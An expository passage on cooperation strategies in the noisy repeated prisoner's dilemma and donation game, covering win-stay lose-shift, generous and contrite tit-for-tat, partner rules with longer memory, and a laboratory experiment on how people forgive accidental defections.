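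Nowak and Sigmund simulated evolving mixtures of probabilistic rules, with mutation supplying new ones. Rules that do badly die out, so a successful rule increasingly meets copies of itself. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) benefits because it corrects mistakes when playing a copy of itself. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, which stops them from spreading and so allowing defectors to invade.

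Wu and Axelrod used the 63 entries from Axelrod's second tournament. People had designed these programs to win, and many of them retaliate heavily or test whether defection will go unpunished. An entry that stops cooperating for good after a mistake has the same effect on WSLS as AllD. Knight and colleagues later tried the same entries among a much wider range of opponents and found that the original field had suited tit-for-tat unusually well.

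Wu and Axelrod preferred the two repaired versions of tit-for-tat, generous and contrite. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. The noise in their study consisted of moves that players did not intend, so the conclusion does not extend to players misreading each other's moves, where contrition does not help.

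Some of the original entrants had already designed programs to escape cycles of retaliation. Otto Borufsen's program, which beat tit-for-tat most often in the reruns by Knight and colleagues, mostly plays like tit-for-tat but can break out of both mutual and alternating defection. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and switches to defection if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative.

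### Tit-for-tat combined with its opposite

Yi and colleagues set out three requirements and searched for rules that meet all of them when wrong moves are rare:

- Two players using the rule must earn close to R.
- The rule must earn more than AllC when it plays AllC, which prevents AllC from drifting in.
- No opponent may be able to exploit the rule repeatedly.

No deterministic memory-one rule qualifies, and only four of the 65,536 deterministic rules that remember two rounds do. These four differ only in how they respond when both players err at once. The rule chosen from them is the one that also recovers from such double mistakes.

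That rule normally plays tit-for-tat. After its own mistake it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of the co-player's last move. It returns to tit-for-tat once mutual cooperation resumes, or if the co-player defects twice in a row while it is cooperating. After one mistaken defection, the outcomes run

DC, DD, CD, CC.

The player who defected by mistake defects again, because the other has just cooperated. It then cooperates while the other retaliates, and both cooperate from the next round. AllC never retaliates, so against it the player keeps defecting and earns 5 per round until another error occurs. Murase and Baek reduce the rule's list of 16 responses to four internal states, two of which are tit-for-tat.

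The combined rule recovers in a weaker sense than GTFT or WSLS, because two players using it can still get stuck in mutual defection or alternation, as two tit-for-tat players can. A cooperating pair falls into either pattern only if a second mistake comes at the wrong moment in the recovery from a first, whereas one mistake is enough to get out. With equal error rates, the pair therefore spends a smaller share of its time in these patterns as errors become rarer. At a 1% error rate, the rule earns about 2.92 against itself.

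The kind of error still matters. If players never cooperate by mistake, two of them eventually fall into mutual defection and stay there, with a long-run payoff of 1. A single misreading also sets off alternating retaliation that lasts until another error, so Yi and colleagues claim resilience to misreadings only when misreadings are much rarer than wrong moves.

### Forgiveness with a longer memory

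Glynatsi and colleagues extend the idea behind GTFT to players who remember the co-player's last n moves. They look for *partner* rules, which never defect first and form an equilibrium in which both players always cooperate. For two rounds of memory in the donation game, a rule is a partner if it meets three conditions:

- After two cooperative moves, it always cooperates.
- After one cooperative move and one defection, it cooperates with a probability of at most 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders.
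- After two defections, it cooperates with a probability of at most 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a partner with a two-round memory can cooperate with probability at most 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two. More generally, if a rule counts defections in the last n rounds without regard to their order, each one lowers the limit by c/(nb). GTFT is the case n = 1.

Tit-for-two-tats fails the second condition. It always forgives a single defection, so a co-player can defect in every other round without ever suffering retaliation.

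These conditions assume that nobody errs. Glynatsi and colleagues find that almost all partners remain approximate equilibria when errors are vanishingly rare, meaning the most a player could gain by switching rules becomes arbitrarily small. Tit-for-tat must be an exception, since it satisfies the conditions for a partner but the gain from switching to AllC doesn't vanish as errors become rarer.

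At a fixed positive error rate ε, their result for the donation game identifies a family of exact equilibria that contains only one rule with a one-round memory. This is GTFT with precisely the generosity that makes cooperating and defecting equally good replies, which works out as

q = 1 − c/[(1 − 2ε)b].

With b = 3, c = 1 and 1% errors, q is 0.66. The best reply would be to always cooperate if GTFT were any less generous, and to always defect if it were any more generous. The paper leaves open whether other partner rules survive a fixed error rate.

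In the paper's evolutionary simulations, populations cooperated at high rates only when partner rules evolved. The rules that evolved with two rounds of memory were less forgiving of a defection in the last round than in the round before, although the conditions treat the two alike. The paper's explanation is that mutation produces only near-partners, which occasionally defect for no reason, and that these rules resist invasion better if they punish at once.

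### What people do when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play donation games for money at a Harvard laboratory. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the main treatments the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8, and b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Two further treatments kept b/c at 4 and used error rates of 1/16 and 0. Players were told when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's actual move, not the intended one.

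At an error rate of 1/8, each player makes one error per game on average. Two tit-for-tat players would then earn 64% of the error-free cooperative payoff, compared with 87.5% for two AllC players. Tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium in any of the noisy treatments.

The researchers considered 20 rules and estimated what share of the players used each, based on the last four games of each session. These are the estimates for b/c = 4:

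| Rule | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 0% | 42% | 9% |
| AllC | 24% | 0% | 6% |
| Grim, including versions that wait for two or three bad rounds | 31% | 12% | 20% |
| AllD | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Other rules | 24% | 13% | 15% |

Errors made people slower to retaliate. When one player defected for the first time after unbroken cooperation, the other kept cooperating 42% of the time in games without errors, 77% at the lower error rate and 66% at the higher one. Many players said afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an accident.

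Players were more likely to overlook a first defection when cooperation was worth more. With an error rate of 1/8, they did so 17% of the time when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 1.5, and between 63% and 67% of the time at the higher ratios. Tit-for-tat was most common at the lowest ratio, with an estimated frequency of 19%.

Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used WSLS in the four main treatments, even at b/c = 4, where it was an equilibrium. They had expected people to find it odd to cooperate after mutual defection, as WSLS does. People also mostly didn't forgive at random, as GTFT does. The main estimates could have counted GTFT players as using tit-for-three-tats, but when the researchers added rules that forgive at random, they still attributed most of the patience to players who looked back over several rounds. Contrite tit-for-tat was not among the 20 rules, so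 the experiment does not show whether people who knew they had defected by accident accepted retaliation for it.
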